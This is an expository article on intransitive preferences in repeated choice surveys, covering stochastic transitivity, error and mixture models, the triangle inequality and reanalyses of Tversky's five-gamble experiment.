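# Non-transitive preferences in repeated choice surveys and the fitting of utility functions to individuals

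## Transitive preferences and what repeated choices show

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options they prefer. Economists and psychologists estimate such functions from answers to questions like "which of these two would you rather have?" and use them to predict other choices. The method depends on transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Survey answers often violate it. People who answer the same questions several times change some of their answers, and the pooled answers can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No utility function fits a cycle, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. A slip, a change of mind and a settled circular preference can all produce the same cycle, but they call for different treatment when estimating what the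 respondent wants.

### Preferences and utility

A person's preference relation is the set of all her judgements of the form "A is at least as good as B". Strict preference, indifference and completeness can be defined from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). She strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Her preferences are complete if she makes at least one of the two judgements for every pair. Many people's preferences are incomplete because, for example, they could not rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, and would not call the two equally bad either.

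With finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that follow a utility function u are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C) imply u(A) ≥ u(C). Conversely, if a person's preferences are complete and transitive, we can construct a utility function by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If she finds A at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score cannot be lower than B's. If she strictly prefers A, its score is higher, because A counts towards its own score but not towards B's. Completeness ensures that this reasoning covers every pair. *Intransitivity of Preferences*, by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), states the result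 for countably infinite sets as well. A further condition is needed for a continuum of options, which surveys never ask about.

A utility function of this kind is ordinal, which means it represents only a ranking, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2, 1. In a cardinal utility function the differences are also meaningful, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Deriving one requires more information than a ranking, such as choices between lotteries or how often a person picks one option over another. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak used frequency in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). They defined the utility gap between a and b as at least as large as the gap between c and d exactly when the person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d. This definition fails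 for people whose choices never vary. Someone who always takes six cents over five, and always takes thousands of dollars over nothing, would have to value the extra cent as much as the thousands of dollars. Some inconsistency is therefore useful to anyone who wants to derive cardinal utilities from choices.

The standard argument that a rational person's preferences must be transitive is the money pump, which *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) traces to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In the version that opens Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. The dean charges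 him $20 for each of three swaps, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship, so he ends up with his original offer and $60 poorer. The main objection, which Frederic Schick raised in 1986, is that if the academic knows all three offers in advance, he will take the assistant post and refuse the next swap because he knows where it leads. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply with a different sequence. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the academic declines, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if he declines that, the assistant post. Any acceptance ends the bargaining. Reasoning backwards, the academic knows he would take the assistant post at the last offer, so he would take the associate post at the offer before it, and this foresight leads him to pay $20 now to keep the offer he already has.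 The argument assumes that his preferences stay fixed throughout, so it does not show that someone who wanted one job on Monday and another on Tuesday is irrational.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

That restriction matters for surveys because researchers use the word "inconsistent" for at least three different things. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) separates variability, where a person wants different things at different times, from preferences that are logically incompatible with the axioms of utility theory. A finer division is useful for survey data. A reversal is a different answer to the same question on a later occasion. A cycle within one round is a circle among the answers a person gives in a single pass through the questions. A majority cycle is a circle among the choices the person made more often than not over many rounds.

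Take a respondent who compares A, B and C in three rounds:

| | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A | B | A | A, B, C |
| Round 2 | B | B | C | B, C, A |
| Round 3 | A | C | C | C, A, B |
| Majority | A | B | C | none |

A respondent's majority choices can form a cycle even when her answers in each round fit a ranking. This happens if, over three such rounds, she picks A over B twice, B over C twice, and C over A twice. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. The opposite can also happen. A respondent whose answers fit the ranking A, B, C in nine rounds and form a cycle in a tenth has a cycle within a round but no majority cycle.

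A respondent can reverse a preference between surveys without having cyclic preferences. If a respondent ranks the options A, B, C in January and B, A, C in March, a utility function fits each month's answers separately. But no single strict ranking fits both months, because it would have to put A above B and B above A. An analyst who wants to account for both sets of answers can let the ranking differ between months, treat one of the answers as a mistake, or allow ties and rank A and B equally.

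In a 1959 book chapter, Davidson and Marschak listed five ways to treat inconsistent answers. One was to deny that the repeated question was the same, since a dollar now and a dollar ten minutes from now might be different options. Another was to treat inconsistency as indifference. A person who chooses A over B and soon afterwards B over A is then indifferent between them, and a person whose choices run in a circle through A, B and C is indifferent among all three. This removes every inconsistency, but they warned that it "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". Someone who picks A over B with a probability of 95% on each occasion has a 64% chance of at least one reversal in 20 repetitions, so longer surveys produce more ties. Ties also spread, because if A ties with B and B with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C, even if the respondent has never chosen C over A.

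More than sixty years later, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested the idea systematically in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% of the participants made choices that fit a strict ranking. Only about a quarter made choices that fit a single ranking across all 75 decisions, even with ties allowed, and about half of that quarter revealed at least one indifference. Allowing ties therefore roughly doubled the number of people whom one utility function could describe. The test was demanding, since choices from the larger menus had to agree with choices from the pairs. Even so, indifference seems to be a real part of the explanation but far from all of it.

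### How many cycles there can be

Most surveys in this field use forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of two options. Three options make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answer patterns. Six of these are rankings of the three options, and the other two are cycles (A over B over C over A, and A over C over B over A). A respondent who tosses a coin for every answer therefore has a one in four chance of producing a cycle in each round.

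With five options there are 10 pairs and 1,024 answer patterns, of which only 120 are rankings, so the coin-tosser produces at least one cycle in 88% of rounds. There are 10 triples, and each can form a cycle in two directions, which gives 20 possible three-option cycles. Longer cycles exist, but they always come with a three-option cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then choosing A over C creates a cycle among A, C and D, and choosing C over A creates one among A, B and C.

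Forced choice also hides ties between options. In their companion paper, *Testing Transitivity of Preferences on Two-Alternative Forced Choice Data* (2010), Regenwetter and his co-authors point out that five options can be ranked in 541 ways if ties are allowed, but only 120 if they are not. A respondent with one of the 421 rankings that include ties cannot report it, and must pick one option whenever a tied pair comes up.

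### Transitivity for choice proportions

Because people don't always answer a repeated question the same way, researchers who repeat questions usually work with choice proportions. P(A,B) is the share of repetitions in which a respondent chose A over B, and under forced choice P(A,B) + P(B,A) = 1. Theorists restate transitivity in terms of these proportions, and most of the literature uses one of two versions.

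Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

Write P(A,B) for the probability that a person chooses A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least ½, then P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

The weak condition rules out majority cycles. It holds exactly when an ordinal utility function fits the majority choices, so a proportion of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. The strong condition also depends on the size of the proportions. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a university adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library for 90% of meetings, the library over the coffee shop for 90%, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop for 70%. Her choices meet the weak condition because 70% is more than half, but they fail the strong condition, which would require her to choose the alumni centre over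 the coffee shop at least 90% of the time.

This failure matters to anyone who wants cardinal utilities. Suppose that P(A,B) depends only on the difference u(A) − u(B) and rises with it. The gap between the alumni centre and the coffee shop is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it must produce a proportion at least as extreme as either smaller gap does. In the Bradley–Terry model, where the proportion is a logistic function of the utility difference, the odds multiply, so two steps at 9 to 1 give 81 to 1, or about 99%. The adviser's 70% is far lower. A utility function can rank her three venues correctly, but no choice of utilities will reproduce how often she picks each one. Davidson and Marschak showed that, for sets of exactly three options, strong stochastic transitivity is necessary and sufficient for a utility function in their frequency sense.

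### Tversky's five gambles

By the late 1960s several experiments had tested for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in people's preferences and found no significant ones. Tversky thought they had used too many options and too few repetitions. He used five gambles and presented every pair 20 times.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
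| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card with the prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate the expected values exactly. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbours on the list, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. This rule leads to a cycle somewhere between a and e. To find such people, he ran a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates. He invited back the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a.

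The students in Tversky's experiment came once a week for five weeks. In each session they went through all ten pairs four times, choosing one gamble from each pair every time, and at the end they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak had found that people almost always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair again, apparently because they remembered it. Davidson and Marschak therefore never showed a pair twice. Tversky repeated the pairs but mixed in ten pairs of other gambles. His students did change their answers, and afterwards they were not sure whether any pair had come up more than once.

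The first student chose gamble a over b in 75% of repetitions, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80%, d over e in 85%, and e over a in 85%. He reversed himself at least once on each of the ten pairs, so his choices were plainly random to some extent, but random variation around a fixed ranking should not produce a cycle of five proportions this far from one half. Among his majority choices, each gamble beat two others and lost to two, so ranking the gambles by number of wins would give a five-way tie. Five of the ten triples were cyclic, which is the most that five options allow.

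Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. For each student, he compared how well the data fitted when the choice proportions were left free and when those that violated transitivity were set to one half. He rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five students. He concluded that some people, under the right conditions, have intransitive preferences that random variability cannot explain, though later reanalyses of the same data have disputed this. He did not claim that such people are common. Because he had picked both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, the six violators among the 18 students he screened cannot be used to estimate a rate in any population.

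The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, and most said that people's preferences ought to be. Tversky was not sure that their choices were irrational. He argued that a shortcut that saves effort and usually gives the right answer may be worth using, even if an experimenter can design a set of gambles on which it produces intransitive choices.

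## Random error in a respondent's answers

A respondent with a transitive ranking can produce a cycle by making one mistake. Suppose she ranks A first, B second and C third, but accidentally clicks on C when choosing between A and C. Her answers are then A over B, B over C and C over A. Other mistakes can't be detected from a single round of answers. If her only mistake is to choose B over A, her answers fit the transitive ranking B, A, C.

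### Slips at a fixed rate

In the simplest model of error, the respondent gets every question wrong with the same probability e, whichever options she is comparing and whatever she answered before. If her true ranking is A, B, C, she can produce a cycle in two ways. She can get only the question about A and C wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or she can get the other two wrong and that one right, with probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives

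P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

When she answers the same question twice, she reverses herself if she gets it wrong exactly once, either the first time or the second:

P(reversal) = 2e(1 − e).

So slips of this kind produce cycles exactly half as often as reversals, for any e. At e = 0.15, about 13% of rounds contain a cycle, and she reverses her answer to about 26% of repeated questions. She makes at least one slip in 39% of rounds, so two thirds of the rounds with a slip still fit some ranking.

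Cycles become much more common with more options. Five options make ten triples, so at the same slip rate the average round contains about 1.3 cyclic triples. The triples are not independent, because they share questions, but this does not affect the average. At least one cycle appears in 59% of rounds, so a researcher who excluded every round with a cycle would discard most of the answers of someone whose preferences are transitive.

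Majority choices are far less vulnerable to slips. Over five rounds, a respondent with a 15% slip rate has a 2.7% chance of getting a given pair wrong more often than right, so the chance that her majority choices among three options form a cycle is 2.6%. Over Tversky's 20 repetitions, slips at this rate almost never produce a cycle. The first student's majority choices among Tversky's five gambles did form one, so any ranking of the gambles contradicts at least one of those choices. He made each choice in the cycle at least 75% of the time, so if he had a fixed ranking, he must have made the same mistake at least 15 times out of 20. At a 15% slip rate, the chance of that on a given pair is about three in a billion. His choices therefore need some other explanation, such as a much higher error rate on some pairs, preferences that changed between sessions, or a real cycle.

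### Noise in the utilities

A fixed slip rate suits accidents like pressing the wrong key, but people also make mistakes because two options are nearly equally good. A random utility model covers this case by giving each option a fixed utility plus a random part that varies each time the respondent chooses. The respondent picks the option with the higher total.

In the version that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927, the random parts are independent and normally distributed. If they all have standard deviation σ, then

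P(A,B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because the difference between two random parts varies more than either part alone. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

| Utility difference | Chooses the better option | Reverses a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
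| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

These figures are for the Bradley–Terry model, but Thurstone's model gives similar ones. If we scale the two models to agree at a difference of 1, Thurstone's gives 89% at a difference of 2 and 97% at a difference of 3.

There is good evidence that people make more errors when the options are closer in value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people bets to accept or decline. They estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time. On the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when the utility difference was larger. In one pair from Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment, the lotteries were identical except that the better one had a 5-point lower chance of paying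 nothing and a 5-point higher chance of paying £20. Only 2 of the 308 participants switched between the first and last rounds. In another pair, both lotteries had an expected value of £6 and awkward probabilities such as 17.5%, and 93 participants switched, so no single slip rate fits both pairs.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a respondent who chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time chooses A over C 94% of the time, because the odds multiply. She produces a cycle in 7.5% of rounds, while her average reversal rate over the three questions is 25%. Cycles are less than a third as common as reversals because a single mistake creates a cycle only on the choice between A and C, which is also the easiest. The model makes cycles equally common in both directions. With a fixed slip rate of 15%, however, A over B over C over A is nearly six times as common as the opposite cycle,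 because it takes one mistake instead of two. A respondent whose cycles mostly run one way may therefore just be making slips.

Error can also produce more cycles than the half-the-reversals rule predicts. *Is Complexity the Problem* (Si, 2026) considers someone who prefers A to B to C but finds A and C hard to compare. She chooses correctly 90% of the time between A and B and between B and C, but only 60% of the time between A and C. If her errors are independent, 33% of her rounds contain a cycle, more than a coin-tosser would produce and more than her average reversal rate of 28%. Like the university adviser's, her choice proportions violate strong stochastic transitivity, so neither Thurstone's model with equal variances nor the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them.

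Both formulas also assume that the noise is symmetrical, so that the option she chooses more often is the one with the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that we cannot test this assumption from choices alone. Suppose x is better than y by 1 on 60% of occasions, and worse by 3 on the other 40%. The respondent usually chooses x, although y is better on average. They propose using response times, since people decide faster when the difference in utility is large. In this example, she would choose y faster than x. If her choices of y are not much faster than her choices of x, x has the higher average utility whatever the shape of the noise.

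### Independent errors

The cycle formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if a mistake on one question does not change the chance of a mistake on the next. Wilcox (2024) tested this in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*. The 204 participants each made 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery, and 12 of the pairs came up twice, 50 choices apart. One appearance came right after a pair in which most people would take the riskier lottery, and the other came right after a pair in which most would take the safer one. If people tended to repeat or alternate their choices, their answers to the identical pairs would differ. The average difference on Wilcox's measure was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.008, so there was no sign of either habit.

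The test covered only the influence of the immediately preceding choice, and a respondent who misunderstands a whole survey will make related mistakes. Still, for well-separated choices between simple lotteries, treating errors as independent seems a reasonable approximation, while assuming equal error rates does not.

### How often people reverse their answers

To measure reversals, researchers have to question the same person more than once. As Si notes, if 60% of a group's choices favour A, each person might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of the people might always choose it.

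Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, ran two such experiments with pairs of gambles. They compared their results with those of two earlier experiments, one by John Hey (2001) and one by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur (2012).

| Experiment | Design | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Spicer and colleagues, first | 155 people, 47 pairs, 4 rounds in one session | 19.3% |
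| Spicer and colleagues, second | 28 people, 72 pairs, 12 rounds over 3 days | 24.0% |
| Hey | 53 people, 100 pairs, 5 sessions on different days | 10.2% |
| Glöckner and Pachur | Some of the pairs in the second experiment, repeated once | 21% |

If all pairs had equal error rates, these figures would imply cycles in 5% to 12% of triples. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Hey's figure covers only neighbouring sessions, while Spicer and colleagues compared every pair of rounds. They also excluded people who often chose an obviously worse gamble, which probably lowered their rates, and then excluded the questions that offered such a gamble, which probably raised them. All four experiments used gambles, so a survey about medical treatments or public policies could have quite different rates.

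Reversals may occur because the preceding questions influence each answer, and most experiments shuffle the questions between rounds. Spicer and colleagues tested this by repeating some rounds in the same order, but people were no more consistent in those rounds. They did reverse themselves more often when the two rounds were further apart, which independent errors around a fixed ranking cannot explain unless the error rate also changes. Accordingly, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, attribute reversals to error only within a block of questions and allow true preferences to change between blocks.

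### Consistency over five rounds

Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment provides the most detailed evidence on how consistency changes with repetition. Participants saw the menus in the same order in the first and last rounds, and in random order in between. They received no feedback, and at the end they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Nobody could leave within the first hour, so participants had little reason to rush.

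| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants whose choices fit a strict ranking | 34% | 42% | 46.5% | 52% | 57.5% |
| Participants who violated transitivity | 25% | 22% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| Participants who deferred at least once | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Average seconds per choice | 20.7 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

People became more consistent while spending less than half as long on each choice. The share who chose an obviously worse lottery from a pair fell from 7% to 3%, so at least some of the improvement came from fewer mistakes.

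Of the quarter of participants whose choices fitted a single ranking throughout, 34 had a strict ranking and 46 had a ranking with ties. To allow for ties, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated every lottery that a person had ever chosen from a menu as tied for best in that menu. This method accommodates people who switch between lotteries they like equally, but it heavily penalizes slips, because one careless click creates a permanent tie. That may be why 74% of the participants still failed to fit a single ranking. In choices between pairs, about half of the participants violated transitivity by this standard, but none had a cycle in which they made the same choice from each pair every time. Unlike Tversky's lotteries, these were not designed to encourage cycles, so this result does not rule out cyclic preferences elsewhere.

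Indifference and noise are hard to tell apart in these data. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested conditions for random utility, and 68 people's choices met them. Of those 68 people, 65 also fitted one fixed ranking with ties. Someone who picks at random between tied options behaves just like someone whose utilities fluctuate slightly around the same value.

The option to defer matters too. If the computer drew a menu for payment on which a participant had chosen "I'm not choosing now", the participant had to decide at the end and lost 50 pence or cents. Participants deferred on 192 of the 1,540 occasions when they saw the pair with awkward probabilities, compared with 13 for a pair in which one lottery was plainly better. Twenty people deferred on the awkward pair all five times. In a forced-choice survey they would have had to pick something, and their picks might well have varied from round to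 round. Dohmen and Gerasimou had no forced-choice group, so we cannot say how many reversals deferral prevented. Deferral did not cause the improvement over time, since about as many people deferred in the last round as in the first. If we ignore deferrals, the share of people whose choices fitted a strict ranking rose from 39% to 68.5%.

### Which rounds to use

Dohmen and Gerasimou recommend that analysts concentrate on the last round, while still checking all the rounds for indifference. They have some direct evidence that the last round is more accurate. Some people had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds. At the end of the experiment, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked them which lottery they now preferred, without saying which choice came first. People named their last choice in 71% of cases and their first in 25.5%, and in the rest they did not know. If mistakes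 had been equally likely in both rounds, people should have named each choice equally often. But they may also have remembered the later choice better, or changed their preferences during the experiment, so the 71% probably overstates how much more accurate the last round was.

Answers can also become more consistent because respondents adopt a simple rule, which may not reflect their preferences. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people reversed their choices less as the rounds went on, but 88% of them also chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often. Expected utility, with a separate attitude to risk for each person, did not fit their choices reliably better or worse over time. They increasingly used the rule of picking the gamble with the lower chance of the worst outcome. Some may have discovered that they wanted to play safe, while others may have got bored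 and settled on a rule that saved them from weighing up the remaining prizes. Either would make answers in the last round look less random.

Using only the last round also discards the repetitions that protect against slips. With a slip rate of 15%, one round gets 15% of pairs wrong, but taking the majority answer across three rounds gets only 6% wrong. A better default is to drop the first round as practice and keep the rest. Spicer and colleagues found that most of the gain in consistency came early, so this should remove much of the extra noise. The analyst should then compare the rankings from the earlier and later rounds. If they agree, the early answers were mostly noisier versions of the later ones, and pooling them does little harm. If they differ, the survey may have changed how people choose, and the analyst has to decide whether to measure first reactions or practised ones.

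## Preferences that change between rounds

A respondent who never makes a mistake can still produce a majority cycle if her ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After offering each pair 30 times, he finds that she chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 20 times each, and he starts to doubt her rationality.

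She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and the places rank A, B, C from nearest to farthest. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and they rank B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and they rank C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but A comes before B on Mondays and Fridays, B before C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C before A on Wednesdays and Fridays.

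Condorcet described this pattern among voters, but here it occurs within one person. The adviser's three teaching days are like three voters, and counting her choices is like counting their votes. Her majority cycle is therefore no evidence that she ever had a cyclic preference. It does show that she was not following a single ranking with error rates below one half, because then she would have chosen the higher-ranked place in each pair more often than not, and there would have been no cycle.

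### The triangle inequality

The mixture model generalizes this example. At each moment the respondent holds one of the possible rankings, each with a fixed probability, and answers according to it without error. P(A,B) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. With three options,

P(A,B) = p(ABC) + p(ACB) + p(CAB),

where p(ABC) is the probability that she holds the ranking A, B, C.

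These probabilities can take any values that add up to 1, but the model still restricts her choice proportions. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so P(A,C) is at least as large as the probability that she holds the first two preferences together. She lacks the first with probability 1 − P(A,B) and the second with probability 1 − P(B,C). The probability that she lacks at least one of them cannot exceed the sum of these, so she holds both with a probability of at least P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1. Hence P(A,C) ≥ P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1, or

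P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold however we label the three options. The name makes more sense if we rewrite it as P(C,A) ≤ P(C,B) + P(B,A), which resembles the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

Jim's adviser meets the condition exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Jim considers switching to the adviser from the earlier example, whose choices were split 90%, 90% and 70%.

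| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Left side of the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | 1.0 (meets it) |
| The other adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | 1.1 (fails) |

The other adviser cannot be choosing by distance, wherever he teaches. If he is closer to A than to B 90% of the time, and closer to B than to C 90% of the time, he must be closer to A than to C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only his rationality is open to question.

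But even he may have a transitive ranking. The respondent in Si's example ranks A above B and B above C but finds A and C hard to compare, so she chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time. The left side of the inequality is then 1.2, a larger violation than the adviser's. A majority cycle is evidence against a fixed ranking with moderate errors, while a violation of the triangle inequality is evidence against changing rankings with no errors. Someone who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A shows both.

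The mixture model is also closely related to the random utility models of the previous section. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* cites a 1960 proof by Block and Marschak that it is equivalent to a random utility model whose only assumption about how the utilities vary is that they never tie. Each draw of the utilities ranks the options, and the probabilities of the different rankings are the weights of the mixture. Choice proportions from Thurstone's model or the Bradley–Terry model therefore always meet the triangle inequality. Because of this equivalence, an analyst who has only the proportions cannot distinguish momentary noise in a respondent's utilities from real changes of mind.

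### More than three options

The three proportions P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. The cube's eight corners are the possible answer patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Under the mixture model, a respondent's point is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, and the set of all such averages is a solid called the linear ordering polytope. The triangle inequalities cut off a pyramid at each cyclic corner, leaving two thirds of the cube's volume. Weak stochastic transitivity instead cuts off a smaller cube at each of these corners, leaving three quarters.

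With five options there are ten proportions, so the cube has ten dimensions. The polytope has 120 corners, one for each ranking, and fills only 5% of the cube, so the mixture model rules out most possible sets of proportions. For up to five options, some mixture of rankings produces exactly a respondent's proportions if and only if those proportions meet all the triangle inequalities. With five options there are 20 of these inequalities.

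With six options, other kinds of inequality appear, and the full list has 910 entries. It grows to 87,472 for seven options and at least 488 million for eight. Researchers can avoid the list by having a computer check directly whether a given point is an average of the corners that represent rankings.

### Tversky's students again

Tversky tested his students for weak stochastic transitivity, so at best he could show that they had no fixed ranking. His significance test was also faulty. Suppose a student is so undecided among three gambles that he always picks at random. His true proportions are all one half, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his majority choices will form a cycle about a quarter of the time. A valid test has to allow for cycles that arise by chance. The usual chi-squared distribution does not apply, because the best-fitting transitive proportions lie on the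 edge of the permitted region. Tversky knew this, but his correction did not work. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with a valid distribution, only one student's violation was still significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper from the preceding 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. But the correction used the most conservative distribution, which guards against the worst case, so the other violations are unproven rather than refuted. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include the mixture model among the candidates.

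Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same eight students against the triangle inequalities. Six students had proportions outside the polytope, but the researchers counted only one violation as significant (p = 0.01), with another on the borderline (p = 0.05 after rounding). They suggest that one significant result among the 18 students Tversky originally screened could be a false alarm. This is possible but not especially likely, because the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or lower is at most about 17% in 18 tests and at most 8% in the eight tests they ran.

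The full test does not reject the mixture model for the first student (p = 0.34), even though his majority choices ran in a circle through all five gambles. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in such a circle, so under the model the probabilities of those choices can add up to at most 4. His observed proportions add up to 4.10, but with 20 repetitions per pair the excess is only about half its standard error. Someone who held each of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd a fifth of the time would make each choice in the circle 80% of the time, and this student made each of them between 75% and 85% of the time.

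It is harder to see why anyone would hold those five rankings. A changing appetite for risk would not explain them if it took the standard form. Suppose the student values a chance p of winning x dollars at p·xʳ, with a higher r when he feels more adventurous. For each pair, he then prefers the larger prize whenever r is above a certain threshold. His majority choice from every pair is therefore his choice at his median r, and those choices fit a ranking. Similarly, Jim's adviser couldn't have a majority cycle if all the classrooms and meeting places were on one straight street. Preferences have to change in more than one respect to produce such a cycle. The mixture model allows this, but it does not explain why the student would rank c, d and e above a, and a above b.

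### People who were not selected for cycles

The same team also reanalysed 107 sets of answers pooled across people. Twelve lay outside the polytope, four of them significantly, and chance alone could produce about five significant violations. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a few people with cyclic preferences would hardly affect a group's proportions. Regenwetter and colleagues do not rely on it either, because participants in some of the studies answered related questions one after another or could change their earlier answers.

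Their own experiment is more informative. They recruited 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois without screening them, and used three sets of five gambles. Each student chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair within a set. They placed other gambles in between so that the students would not remember their earlier choices. Each student made 818 choices in total and played one of the chosen gambles for real.

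| Set of gambles | Prizes | Students outside the polytope | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars | $22.40 to $28.00 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal expected values of $8.80 | $20.00 to $31.43 | 8 | 1 |
| Gift certificates of equal value | For example, about 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals | 6 | 0 |

Two significant results in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce. However, both came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01. False positives would rarely coincide like that, so this student may be a real exception.

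The experiment does not show that the other students' rankings changed. The team also tested weak stochastic transitivity on the same data, and only three of the 54 data sets violated it significantly. In 34 of the 54, the observed proportions met both conditions outright, so one ranking with noise could account for them as well as a mixture could.

The researchers estimated how often their test would detect a violation by simulating a respondent for each of 1,000 random points outside the polytope. The test correctly rejected the mixture model in 76.6% of cases. But points drawn from such a large region include many gross violations, and the test would detect mild ones less often. It would miss some cyclic preferences entirely. For example, a respondent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and rank the options C, B, A the other half. Then P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both one half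 and P(A,C) is zero, which satisfies the triangle inequality even though her preferences are cyclic half the time.

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* extends the evidence beyond ordinary gambles by testing the moral preferences of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings. The single-ranking model fitted poorly when it allowed only low error rates, so these people were not simply following firm moral rankings with a few slips. Bayesian model comparison, which favours models that exclude results that don't occur, favoured the mixture.

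*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* covers people with damage to part of the frontal lobes. Participants chose 15 times from each of ten pairs of artworks, ten pairs of brands and ten pairs of gambles. Those with the damage had less stable preferences than the others, but all of them made choices that fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity, as did most of the other participants.

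### Why counting cycles is misleading

Many researchers measure intransitivity by counting the cycles in a person's answers. Regenwetter and colleagues did this for their 18 students by grouping each student's first answers to the ten pairs into one round, the second answers into another, and so on. This gave each student 20 rounds of ten triples, or 200 triples, for each set of gambles. The student who significantly violated the triangle inequalities had 29 cyclic triples in one set and 46 in the other. Twelve data sets with no significant violation had more than 29 cyclic triples, and one student had 49 but met every triangle inequality.

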